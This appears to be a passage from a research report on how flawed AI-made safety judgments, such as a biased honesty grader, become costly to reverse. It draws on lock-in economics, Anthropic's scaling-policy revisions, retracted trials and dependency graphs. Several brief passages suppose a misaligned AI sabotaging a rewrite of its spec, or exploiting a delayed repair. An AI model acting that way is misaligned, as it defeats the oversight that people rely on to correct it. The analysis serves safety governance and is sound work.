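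Liebowitz and Margolis count only the last of these as inefficient, and they think it requires very restrictive conditions. They test the idea on an example of Arthur's, in which the first person to adopt technology A gains 10 and the first to adopt B gains 4. The first adopter picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next person. But B improves faster as people adopt it, so if everyone's gain depends on the final number of users, B is better for all of them once there are more than 30.

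If people know these figures and expect many users, they will choose B from the start. If nobody knows them, choosing A is an unavoidable error. Harmful lock-in requires that somebody knows B is better while the people choosing can see only their own immediate gain. Even then, the owner of B could profit by subsidising the first users and recovering the money from later ones.

Liebowitz and Margolis also weigh the work of organising a switch against its benefits. If bringing all the users together would take more effort than the switch is worth, staying with A is the right decision, however much they regret it.

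Liebowitz and Margolis use the contest between two home video formats, Sony's Betamax and VHS, as their historical example. They dispute the common belief that Betamax was better and lost by bad luck. Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, so increasing returns should have favoured it. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. The two were technically very similar, except that the larger VHS cassette could record for longer, which buyers cared about. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the evidence that QWERTY is an inferior keyboard.

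This case shows that a large early lead can disappear quickly when users can see the difference for themselves, though one case can't show that harmful lock-in is rare. Anyone could tell whether a tape was long enough for a film, but users of an honesty grader can't tell in the same way whether its scores are right.

### When nobody could have known

A flawed AI-made safety judgment falls under the second degree if nobody could have found the flaw at the time. In that case, the company made the best decision it could, and its later difficulty in reversing the judgment is bad luck.

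But the classification is harder because Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether anyone had the necessary information *or could have obtained it*. An engineer could have discovered the grader's bias, perhaps in an afternoon, by comparing the scores of long and short honest answers. Redwood Research thought the training error that exposed Claude models' reasoning to graders would have been nearly as easy to find. By this standard, both mistakes were avoidable.

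That is a little unfair to the people involved, because the right check is obvious only afterwards. An engineer who didn't already suspect a length bias would have had to test for many other possible biases too, so we should count the effort of the whole search. A fairly broad search would still have been worthwhile for a grader that will influence several models and a release policy.

The classification can also change over time. During the detection lag, the company keeps using the grader because it thinks the grader works, so switching costs don't affect its decision. Lock-in can begin only once someone finds the flaw. If the company then does nothing, even though repair would bring more benefit than it costs, an error that was unavoidable at first becomes avoidable. Liebowitz and Margolis would include the harm to users in that comparison, as well as the company's own costs.

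### Why institutions change less easily than products

Pierson accepts that markets often correct mistakes but argues that political institutions have much weaker ways of doing so. A dissatisfied employee can look for another job, while a citizen who dislikes a law must obey it or persuade many others to change it. People in power can use their position to write rules that give them more power. Politics also has no equivalent of profit to show whether a policy is working, and years may pass between a decision and its effects. Officials who expect to leave soon have little reason to pursue improvements that will arrive later. Many political institutions also have decision rules designed to favour the status quo.

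Written rules also help people predict one another's behaviour, which is a reason to keep even a mediocre rule. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares the codes and information channels that organisations depend on to long-lasting machinery. An organisation that replaces its codes and channels has to rebuild the way its members work together.

As evidence of persistence, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled at least 1% of the population (half that for groups open to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades, and ten were still above it about a century or more after their founding. This shows that large organisations can last a long time, but not that their members would have been better off with different ones, which is what Liebowitz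 and Margolis would want to know. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets but were more cautious about institutions, noting that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

An AI company's safety policy has some features of both settings. The company competes with others and can change its own rules without an election. Inside the company, though, the policy works much like a law. A team that prefers a different honesty test must still use the required one. Competition won't necessarily correct a flawed test, because customers can't see how accurate it is.

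### Four kinds of inertia

Forethought, a research organisation, applies similar reasoning to *model specs*, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. It predicts that the behaviour these specs set will strongly influence much more powerful models, even though OpenAI writes its spec for the next three months at most and Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. Forethought describes four kinds of inertia that could cause this influence.

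*Direct inertia* comes from models themselves, mainly because developers train new models on old models' outputs. Later models may also learn how "Claude" or "ChatGPT" behaves from what people write about them online. Forethought thinks developers can easily counteract this when a behaviour is specific and noticeable. Abstract attitudes could be much harder to change quickly.

*Institutional inertia* arises because a company has made other choices to fit the spec. The lawyers, engineers and executives who agreed on the old text would have to agree on a new one, and the company might have to redesign its training methods. People who worked on the document may also be proud of it. Finally, billions of conversations have revealed many of the old spec's faults, and a new spec would have unknown ones. The risk of unknown faults is often a good reason to move slowly, and it applies equally to replacing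 a grader whose biases the staff have learned to allow for.

*User-and-developer inertia* comes from people outside the company. Users dislike changes to a model they are used to, which is why OpenAI had trouble withdrawing GPT-4o. Other companies also write software that relies on the model to refuse blatantly harmful requests, and they might have to add their own filters if it stopped. Forethought points out that this inertia affects only existing uses of AI, and that the most important uses may not have begun yet.

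*Norm-setting inertia* comes from public expectations. If everyone knows that the main chatbots are politically impartial, a government that demanded a partisan one would attract attention. Forethought expects this inertia to protect good standards more often than bad ones, but considers it unclear how strong the effect is overall.

This is an argument about what is likely, and Forethought doesn't measure any of the four. Its subject also differs from an AI-made safety judgment, because a spec sets a goal and people can disagree about goals indefinitely. A judgment that a grader detects dishonesty is either right or wrong, and a good enough experiment could discredit the grader in a day. Institutional inertia would still affect whether anyone ran that experiment and how soon the company acted on the result.

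Policies might be hardest to change when AI is advancing fastest. Forethought imagines a few months in which each generation of models quickly designs a better one. The people in charge would face so many urgent decisions that they would probably keep the previous spec as the safe default, perhaps without noticing that they were making a choice. AI systems could help them rewrite it, but might be worse at this than at tasks with a clear measure of success, and a misaligned system could sabotage the rewrite. The same pressures would make them more likely to keep whatever test the previous model had passed.

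Forethought recommends preparing alternatives in advance and watching for "wet cement" moments, when a new use of AI has no settled defaults yet. These moments are like the first draws from the urn. One may be coming soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on a policy framework about how quickly AI development proceeds. If the framework includes a way to measure that pace, the measure will be easiest to change before other companies and lawmakers start using it.

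### One threshold through nine versions

Readers can follow one threshold through several revisions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. People wrote the threshold, but other rules and assessments depend on it as they would on an AI-made judgment. It concerns how far AI can automate or accelerate AI research, and it is meant to warn of the point at which AI progress might begin to speed itself up.

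The following history comes from the log of changes since the first version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from the notes that Anthropic published on each update.

| Version | Date | Changes to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | No threshold for AI research, but a model able to replicate and adapt on its own would trigger stronger safeguards |
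| 2.0 | October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development; replication became only a prompt for more testing |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the threshold in two: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the growth of AI systems |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy; described acceleration as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
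| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made clear that this meant doubling the progress of AI abilities, not doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Excluded cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is steady or slowing |

The other three updates did not change this threshold. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

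A company can now meet the threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the pace of progress in AI abilities might double, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling is a demanding standard. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, their combined growth would be ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean fitting two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase.

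Changing the policy takes relatively little formal work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish the new version by the date it takes effect, with a record of the differences. The log includes reasons for the revisions but no estimate of how much work they took.

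Even so, an early version of Anthropic's policy made one test awkward to replace. It specified placeholder tasks for measuring a model's autonomy, and staff switched to an evaluation they considered stronger. On one reading of the policy, they should have changed the document first, and Anthropic later listed this among the cases where it hadn't met the full letter of its own rules. Version 2.0 stopped specifying evaluations in advance because, Anthropic explained, its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

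Other parts of the policy depend on the research threshold. A model that crosses it is "highly capable", and that label helps determine when an outside expert must review Anthropic's risk reports. The label also determines when Anthropic must delay development, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Each time Anthropic redefines the threshold, it changes when these duties apply. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also needed a section to explain the new definition.

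Four revisions in the 21 months after it first appeared suggest that the threshold's wording isn't locked in. But easy revision carries the opposite risk, that a company will relax a standard as its models approach it. The July change ruled out one way of meeting the threshold. Anthropic's stated reason was that the threshold is supposed to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. In version 3.0, Anthropic also narrowed its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that if one developer paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. Critics could see that change as a retreat, though defenders could say Anthropic was learning.

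Later events suggest that the revised threshold still had some force. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, examined part of the August report with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both conclusions can be true, since one is about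 a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

Anthropic has used automated AI research as a warning sign in every version of its policy since October 2024, though the wording has changed a good deal. The sign may have lasted because it is a good one, in which case keeping it does no harm. If it turned out to be a poor one, Anthropic would have to reconsider much more than a definition.

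### When thresholds become law

Other organisations can also build on a company's policy, and the company can't revise their work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, laws that drew on earlier ideas did not change.

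Two of these laws also rely on a provisional measure. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Lawmakers used the number of calculations as a proxy for dangerous abilities because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while abilities are difficult to measure even afterwards. But the proxy gets less accurate as better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

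Several duties depend on these numbers. A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold must evaluate it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In California, developers of models above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. Companies have hired staff and set up procedures to meet these requirements, so even a sensible change to either threshold would create work for them.

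Both laws provide for updating the threshold, but California's is harder to change. In Europe, the Commission can amend the number and add other indicators without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose one. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can't change them itself, so a flawed threshold will stay in force until the legislature passes another bill.

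### Telling lock-in from high cost

Harmful lock-in occurs when people keep a flawed judgment even though reversing it would be worth all the work and expense. A reversal can be very difficult without lock-in. A company might spend months replacing the honesty grader and still finish the job, or it might decide, after an honest calculation, that a small bias isn't worth the work and expense of correcting.

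The most useful evidence comes from new teams, which have no old work to repair. If they choose a better grader as soon as the flaw is known, the old one persists only where it is hard to replace. If they choose the flawed grader because they need scores they can compare with everyone else's, more work is still coming to depend on it for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after OpenAI dropped the benchmark, but that is ambiguous evidence because a section in a system card is easy to include. It would be stronger evidence of lock-in if a company made the score a condition of some new decision.

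Managers could also offer one team the money and time to switch. If only the lack of these was holding the team back, it should accept. If it refuses because its results would no longer be comparable with other teams' results, funding one team won't solve the problem. The managers can then ask each team whether it would switch if all the others did. If most say yes but none switches, the teams have a coordination problem, which a common switch date might solve.

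The reasons people give for keeping a judgment also help show whether it is locked in. Staff who defend a threshold by showing that it still tracks the danger are treating it as a claim that could be wrong. If they can only list the reports and contracts that use it, they are showing that other work depends on it, not that it is accurate. A company that is only postponing an expensive repair should also be able to say what would change its mind, such as evidence that the grader's bias had altered a release decision.

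## Does a mistake cost more to undo the longer it stands?

A company that puts off replacing its honesty grader is guessing how much effort the same repair will take next year. In measurements from software and medicine, the passage of time explains little by itself, and much seems to depend on what people have built on the mistake in the meantime. These findings are more mixed than what programmers have long taught, which is that later repairs take far more effort. Nobody has compared the effort of reversing AI-made safety judgments of different ages, so the closest evidence is these measurements, which concern mistakes by people.

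### Boehm's curve

The software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that defects get more expensive to fix as a project goes on. An often-reproduced chart in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* shows this for a mistake in the requirements, the description of what a program must do. If the mistake costs one unit to fix during the requirements stage, it costs about five during design, ten during coding and 50 during testing. In Boehm's data for large projects, the cost rose roughly a hundredfold before customers received the program.

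The usual explanation is that more work comes to depend on the mistake, and that work has to be changed too. Steve McConnell, who writes about software development, pointed out that changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the user manual.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the data behind Boehm's curve. Boehm had used data from large 1970s systems at four American companies (IBM, Bell Labs, TRW and GTE). The individual measurements are not public, and in two of the four sources it is unclear whether "cost" meant working time or money. Boehm's own figures for small projects gave a much flatter curve.

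Nearly every later reference that Menzies and colleagues found led back to Boehm. A report on NASA projects, for instance, listed nine sets of figures as results of earlier studies. Only Boehm's came from real project data. Four were fictitious examples, and another came from a pen-and-paper exercise.

A few later sources do have their own data, but their results conflict. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that defects on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they didn't provide the raw figures. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, by contrast, certain minor defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

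### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, most of them in the United States and Mexico. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers time their work to the minute and record when each defect was introduced and removed. The typical team had six people and finished in 61 days. The researchers estimated the time per defect by dividing the total time a team spent on a checking stage, such as a code review or a test, by the number of defects it fixed there.

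The table compares the earliest check with the latest stage that had at least 30 defects of each kind. All times are in minutes.

| When the mistake entered | Median, earliest check | Median, latest stage | 90th percentile, earliest check | 90th percentile, latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 11 | 32 | 46 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | 35 | 53 |
| Requirements | 13 | 24 | 42 | 126 |
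| Design | 11 | 14 | 37 | 44 |
| Coding | 10 | 16 | 35 | 60 |

Planning mistakes showed a threefold increase, the only one that passed the researchers' statistical tests. Requirements mistakes are probably the closest match to a flawed safety judgment, because so much later work rests on them. Their median time nearly doubled and their 90th percentile tripled, but the times varied so much that chance could explain both increases. The results rule out anything like a fiftyfold rise on projects of this kind, but not a doubling or tripling for the decisions that other work relies on most.

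The sample also has no data from after delivery, the period that matters most for safety judgments. Menzies and colleagues answer that Boehm's curve climbs steeply before delivery too, so some of the rise should have been visible. That is a fair reply to Boehm, but most of the work that depends on a grader comes after somebody approves it, and a 61-day project leaves little time for work to build on a mistake. The researchers didn't separate serious defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. Teams that choose such a disciplined method may also be better than most at keeping repairs small. Two of the four researchers disclose that they worked for the institute that developed the method.

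### How both results could be right

Menzies and colleagues suggest five explanations for the missing effect and say that each still needs testing. The steep rise in cost may be a relic of the punch-card era, may occur only intermittently, or may be limited to very large systems. Modern methods may also have reduced it, as may modern tools, which make it easier to reorganise old code.

All five are compatible with the idea that Boehm's stages roughly measured how much later work depended on a mistake. By the time testers reached a large system in the 1970s, many people's work depended on its requirements. On a six-person project that lasts two months, little work has had time to build on a mistake, and the people who made it still remember why.

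Modular design would reduce how much harder a mistake becomes to fix over time by limiting how far a correction spreads. Engineers divide the system into parts that communicate through fixed interfaces, so they can change the inside of one part without touching the rest. Menzies and colleagues give the example of an aircraft carrier. A bad decision about the ship itself may be too expensive to change, but programmers can keep rewriting the software for its lifts and radar displays as long as the interfaces are well defined.

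Short release cycles expose mistakes before much work has accumulated and get repairs to users quickly. When Menzies and colleagues were writing, Facebook distributed a new version of its software every day, which took about half an hour.

Even in a missile defence system with a million lines of code, the cost of fixes rose only slowly through coding and testing, and changes to the design took about twice the effort of other changes. Boehm himself attributed the slow rise to the developers' early work on the riskiest parts of the design.

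Some systems that depend on the honesty grader are modular in this sense. A program that sends answers to the grader and receives scores could switch to a better grader, though someone would have to reset any threshold. But replacing the grader would not change a model already trained on its scores.

### Retracted trials in medicine

Science is a better test of what happens when a mistake stands for years, because anyone can build on a published result and no project manager tracks who has. Medical research is especially useful here. Its *systematic reviews* collect the studies on a question, and a *meta-analysis* combines their results into one estimate. If a journal later retracts one of the studies, researchers can recalculate the estimate without it.

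In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) started with 1,330 retracted trials and searched more than 82,000 citations for reviews that had used the trials' data. They found 847 such reviews, which contained 4,095 affected meta-analyses. They reproduced 3,902 of these exactly, then recalculated each one without the retracted trials.

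| Effect of removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Neither direction nor statistical significance changed | about 79% |
| Significance changed | 16.0% |
| Direction changed | 8.4% |
| Both changed | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The rows overlap, and the percentages account for many meta-analyses sharing a trial or a review. Most of the estimates held up because the typical affected meta-analysis had only one retracted trial, which made up about a sixth of its studies. Small meta-analyses were more fragile. The odds that the direction would change were 2.6 times as high with ten studies as with 20 or more. In 5% of cases, every study had been retracted.

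The worst-affected results came from 68 reviews, and Xu and colleagues found 157 clinical guideline documents that used evidence from those reviews. Their recommendations were not necessarily wrong, because a guideline can cite a review without using the result that changed. For example, one review of drugs for nausea after surgery reported more nausea with droperidol than with granisetron. Removing the retracted trials left three of the 19 studies, and the difference disappeared, but a 2014 guideline that cited the review hadn't used that comparison. The same guideline did call the safety of such drugs "well established", and all eight trials behind the review's comparison of dizziness on droperidol and on a placebo have now been retracted.

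Other evidence is more reassuring. *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, cites a study of 50 meta-analyses in which Fanelli and colleagues found that retractions had little influence, though they thought the effect probably varied with the context.

Checking the results took a lot of labour. Xu and colleagues trained 60 student volunteers to extract the data in two independent groups, and still couldn't reproduce 193 of the results, often because the original reviews had left out details. Rechecking AI-made safety judgments would run into the same problem wherever teams had not recorded which grader or dataset they used.

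### Dependents that appear after a retraction

Journals took a median of 21 months to retract these trials, and a quarter of the retractions took more than seven years. Xu and colleagues found that 38% of the reviews that used them came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted. This was less common in leading general medical journals. In a study described by CRESS, a French research centre for epidemiology and statistics, 74% of 50 reviews in those journals had appeared before the retraction, and about a quarter had not.

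Papers can keep citing a falsified trial for years after its retraction. In 2005 a medical journal published a trial in which omega-3 fatty acids appeared to reduce inflammation in people with a chronic lung disease. The journal retracted it in October 2008, after the authors' university determined that one of them had falsified data. By the end of that year, 32 publications had cited the trial. Another 116 cited it over the next 11 years, and of the 112 whose wording researchers could check, 107 didn't mention the retraction. Readers could easily miss the retraction notice, which appeared above the article on only four of 12 websites where they might search for it.

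By 2019, more than 2,500 further publications had cited the papers that cited the trial. Most probably used nothing from the trial itself. Of 152 that cited recent papers describing its methods or results, 23 seemed to repeat some of the false information, and 18 of those had cited the same review article. Correcting that review early might have prevented most of the known indirect damage.

It is less clear how much an official warning helps. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* (2026) describes an analysis of 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them and attached some other notice to 79, on average five years after publication. Citations followed much the same pattern whether or not a paper had a notice, peaking about four to five years after publication, so the typical warning arrived near or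 after the peak. Jodi Schneider, who studies the quality of scientific information, told The Scientist that she was not convinced the result would hold more generally. It conflicts with an earlier comparison by Mott and colleagues, in which citations to 218 retracted trials fell by 46% within a year, relative to similar trials in the same journals.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied many retracted papers and concluded that significant harm tends to come late and to fall more heavily on papers that cite the retracted work indirectly. They estimate harm from citation patterns, which is much rougher than recalculating a result. If they are right, counting direct dependents soon after a mistake would underestimate the eventual repair.

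Notifying people of an error often doesn't lead them to correct their work, either. When researchers alerted systematic reviewers who had cited retracted trials, 89% of the reviews still had no correction a year later. The equivalent for an AI-made safety judgment would be withdrawing the judgment while most of the work that relied on it remains uncorrected.

### Keystone citations

A method for finding the citations that matter would greatly reduce this work. Fu and Schneider (2020), in *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework*, estimate that more than 800,000 articles directly cite a retracted paper, many of them only as background or to criticise it. They call a statement a *keystone* if its unreliability would threaten the argument for one of a paper's main findings. A keystone citation supports such a statement, so if the cited work proves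 unreliable, the finding needs checking.

They applied the idea to a fault in chemistry software. Chemists used a set of scripts to predict how a molecule would appear in a magnetic resonance measurement, then compared the prediction with a real measurement to identify the molecule. One script gave different answers on different computers because Windows, Mac and Linux systems sort files in different orders. According to a news headline, the fault might have caused errors in more than 100 studies, and the chemists who discovered it named ten recent papers as affected.

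Fu and Schneider found that six of the ten papers were safe. Three had cited the scripts' accompanying article only to justify a standard statistical step, two had used an earlier part of the procedure that didn't involve the faulty script, and one had mentioned the method as a past success. The other four had used the method to calculate results that supported their main findings. Even those four might be correct, because the error appeared only on certain operating systems. The papers didn't name the system used, so only their authors could settle the question.

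Ten papers are far too few to give a general rate, and Fu, a chemist with a doctorate, had to read each one. Fu and Schneider suggest that an expert could write a short list of questions about how a fault might affect a paper, and people without the same training could use it to sort hundreds of citing papers. For the honesty grader, the questions might be whether a team used the grader's scores to make a decision, whether the answers varied in length, and whether any independent evidence supported the same decision.

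Independent evidence is the main reason later work survives when a judgment it relies on turns out to be wrong. Losing one of several citations is usually less serious than losing the only one, just as removing one study is less likely to change a large meta-analysis than a small one. Work that relies on the honesty grader would be less protected if its other evidence came from graders built on the same model, since those could share the honesty grader's bias.

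Suppose the grader has 40 dependents, each of which takes one day to recheck and ten days to redo. If a fifth of them turn out to be unsound, the company needs 40 days to recheck them all and 80 days to redo the unsound ones, or 120 days in total. Redoing everything would take 400 days. Each new dependent still adds work, but only three days on average instead of ten.

Mistakes are harder to undo after a training run. Researchers can drop a retracted trial from a meta-analysis and recalculate the result because the trials remain separate entries. Training mixes the influence of every score into the same weights, so engineers can't subtract the bad scores afterwards. They can test whether the model shows the bias, but passing doesn't prove that the bad scores had no effect, whereas recalculating a meta-analysis shows how much the retracted trial changed the result.

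### Will AI make reversal cheap?

If better tools helped to flatten Boehm's curve, AI could flatten it further. At the hourly rates Chen and colleagues gave, $4 for an AI agent and $150 for a person, 400 hours of rechecking would cost $1,600 instead of $60,000. Agents can also work in parallel, so the company would spend less time without whatever it has withdrawn.

The rapid replacement of models also helps keep mistakes from becoming harder to undo. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 in about four months. Once a company stops using a model, it no longer has to repair that model, and any tool made only for it stops being a dependent. If a judgment gained ten dependents a month and each stayed in use for six months, it would never have more than about 60 at a time, so a five-year-old mistake would take no more work to undo than a one-year-old mistake.

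This argument is strong where labour makes up most of the cost and old work disappears, but neither condition holds for the largest projects that build on a flawed judgment. A training run occupies the same processors for the same number of weeks whether a person or an AI system starts it, and cheap labour doesn't shorten the queue for those processors. OpenAI didn't repeat every training run affected by its grading error.

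Retiring a model also leaves in place whatever its successors have learned from it, as with GPT-5.5's goblins. The company would also have to remove the old model's answers from its training data and retire the models that had already learned from those answers.

Cheap AI labour also lets a company build new dependents faster. Suppose AI lets the company build on the grader ten times as fast and cuts the cost of each repair to a fifth. If the mistake takes as long to detect as before, the company has ten times as many dependents to repair, and the reversal costs twice as much in total. If AI instead makes building five times as fast and cuts the cost of each repair to a tenth, the reversal costs half as much. Nobody knows which case is closer to safety work, and the answer may differ between datasets, which an agent can regenerate overnight, and policies, which people have to agree on.

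*AI Debt* (2026) argues that studies of AI's productivity usually count only the time saved by the person using it. When that person doesn't check the output properly, the work of checking and correcting it passes to colleagues, managers, reviewers and others further along. A safety team could use AI to recheck the grader's 40 dependents in an afternoon, without properly checking the output, and leave 40 other teams to find out whether the new verdicts were better than the old ones.

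The most serious difficulty is that the AI doing the repair may share the flaw. If eight of the 40 dependents are unsound and an independent checker catches nine out of ten faults, it will miss about one. A checker that learned from the old grader's scores might also mistake length for honesty and pass all eight. The company would have paid little for the recheck and would trust the faulty work more than before. It can reduce this risk by planting a few known faults for the checker to find, or by having people recheck a random sample, which doesn't need to be large to expose a checker that misses everything.

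Leaving the repair to future AI systems, which should be cheaper and more capable, makes sense for a minor fault in a model that the company will retire soon. As a general plan, it has two of the problems that Wallich and Douglas raise: the company can't know when the repair will become possible, and an AI system might exploit the gap in the meantime. The company would also have to decide whether the future system was safe enough to trust with the repair, and it might be using the flawed grader to decide. This circularity would matter less in Redwood Research's "Basin of Good Deference", where errors shrink with each generation. But a developer would need some evidence of being in the basin that didn't depend on the flawed grader.

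### Flat, rising and sudden costs

A judgment should stay about as hard to reverse over time if it gains few dependents, or if old dependents go out of use as fast as new ones appear. The difficulty should also change little if every dependent can switch to a better grader through the same interface. Small software projects with short cycles come close to this, and a grader that a company uses only for a weekly report and never for training might too.

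The effort needed to undo a mistake is more likely to rise steadily when many teams use the flawed judgment in similar ways and nobody retires their work. Even if most of that work would remain sound, somebody has to check each piece. How fast the effort rises then depends mainly on how quickly people can tell whether a piece depends on the judgment or only mentions it, and on whether new work stops relying on the judgment once the flaw is known.

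A mistake can suddenly become harder to undo for reasons other than the start of a large training run. A widely used summary can repeat it, as the review of omega-3 research did, and become the source that everyone else cites. Engineers may delete the data needed for a repair, or the only person who knows how a filter works may leave. If the company discovers that its AI checker shares the grader's bias, the cost of the 400 hours of rechecking rises from $1,600 back to $60,000 in a day.

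A mistake can also become easier to undo over time. A better test might let engineers clear most of the dependents automatically, or the company might retire the last model trained on the grader's scores. A manager who expects either soon has good reason to delay repairing old work, but not to let new projects keep using the grader.

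## How can the growth of dependents be mapped and measured?

A manager deciding whether to postpone a repair needs to know what depends on the flawed judgment today and how fast the number of dependents is growing. A *dependency graph* can show both. Its points are judgments, datasets, models, tests and policies, and an arrow runs from each one to its direct dependents. As with Fu and Schneider's keystone citations, merely mentioning an item doesn't count as depending on it. Each item also has a date and an estimate of the work needed to redo it.

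No AI company appears to have published a graph like this for its AI-made safety judgments. The real maps below cover software packages and openly shared models, and the grader example is invented.

### Adding up the cost

The reversal cost at a particular date is the total cost of all the items that existed by then and can be reached by following arrows out from the judgment, either directly or through other items. Each item counts once, however many routes lead to it.

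Suppose the company in the hypothetical case keeps such a graph, and only one project, run A, uses the honesty grader directly. Run A trains a model with the grader's scores as rewards. Engineers use that model to build a data filter, F, and as the judge in an evaluation, E. Run B starts from A's checkpoint and trains on examples that F selected. Policy P allows the release of any model that passes E, and run C trains on answers written by B's model. One unit of cost might be $10,000 of labour and computing.

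| Item | Week it appears | Rests on | Cost to redo | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 2 | Grader | 10 | 10 |
| Filter F | 4 | A | 1 | 11 |
| Evaluation E | 5 | A | 2 | 13 |
| Run B | 8 | A and F | 20 | 33 |
| Policy P | 10 | E | 3 | 36 |
| Run C | 12 | B | 40 | 76 |

Reversal costs 10 if someone discovers the grader's bias in week 3, 13 in week 6, 33 in week 9 and 76 in week 13. A manager would also have to count the work of correcting the grader and the lost use of whatever the company withdraws, which these figures exclude. Run A is the only direct dependent throughout, so a company that counted only direct dependents would see no growth after week 2.

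Two routes lead from the grader to B, one directly from A and one through F, and both continue to C. Adding up the costs route by route would count B and C twice and give 136. The growth is also uneven, since C alone adds more to the running total than everything before it.

Engineers also have to redo A before F, F before B and B before C, and those four items account for 71 of the 76 units. Only E and P can overlap with the later runs, so hiring more people would not shorten the repair by much.

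Testing can reduce the total considerably. If tests clear B of any influence from A and F, then C is clear as well, since it rests only on B, and the total falls to 16 units. The tests would have to check for both influences, because even if B had lost the habits it inherited with A's weights, F might have passed on the same bias through the examples it selected. The reduction of 60 units depends entirely on finding no influence, and standard tests missed the misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found, so the tests would also need to be broad.

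Retiring A does much less. If the company stops using A's model in week 11, it no longer has to repeat that run, but the filter, the evaluation and the later runs have already absorbed whatever A passed on. The work needed for a reversal in week 13 is 66 instead of 76. Anyone who keeps such a graph should mark A as retired rather than delete it, because without A no arrows would connect the grader to anything else, and the reversal would appear to require no work.

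The dates and versions matter when a flaw begins partway through an item's life. Suppose an update in week 6 introduced the grader's flaw. Run A used the grader in week 2, so the flaw didn't affect A or anything built on it, and the correct count of affected dependents is zero. A graph with a single point for all versions of the honesty grader would give 76. This is one reason Perspective API's unnumbered updates caused so much trouble for researchers who used its scores.

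### How far a change can reach

Software researchers have a standard measure of this kind of spread, called *propagation cost*. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, define it as the average percentage of a program's parts that a change to one randomly chosen part could affect.

They illustrate it with a system of six parts, in which A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. They put these links into a table, the matrix M, with a row and a column for each part and a 1 wherever the row's part uses the column's part. Multiplying M by itself gives the links that take two steps, such as A to E, and multiplying by M again gives those that take three, such as A to F.

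Adding up all these matrices, along with one that links each part to itself, gives the *visibility matrix*, which has a 1 wherever any chain of links connects two parts. In the example, there are six links from a part to itself, five direct links, three of two steps and one of three steps. These fill 15 of the 36 cells, so the propagation cost is 15/36, or about 42%.

MacCormack and colleagues used the measure to compare programs that do the same job. They expected volunteers in different places to write more modular software than a company team working closely together, and all their comparisons supported this. The volunteers' programs had propagation costs of about 7% to 24%, compared with about 23% to 54% for the others, mostly from companies. In Solaris, an operating system with some 12,000 source files, a change to one file could on average affect more than 2,400 others.

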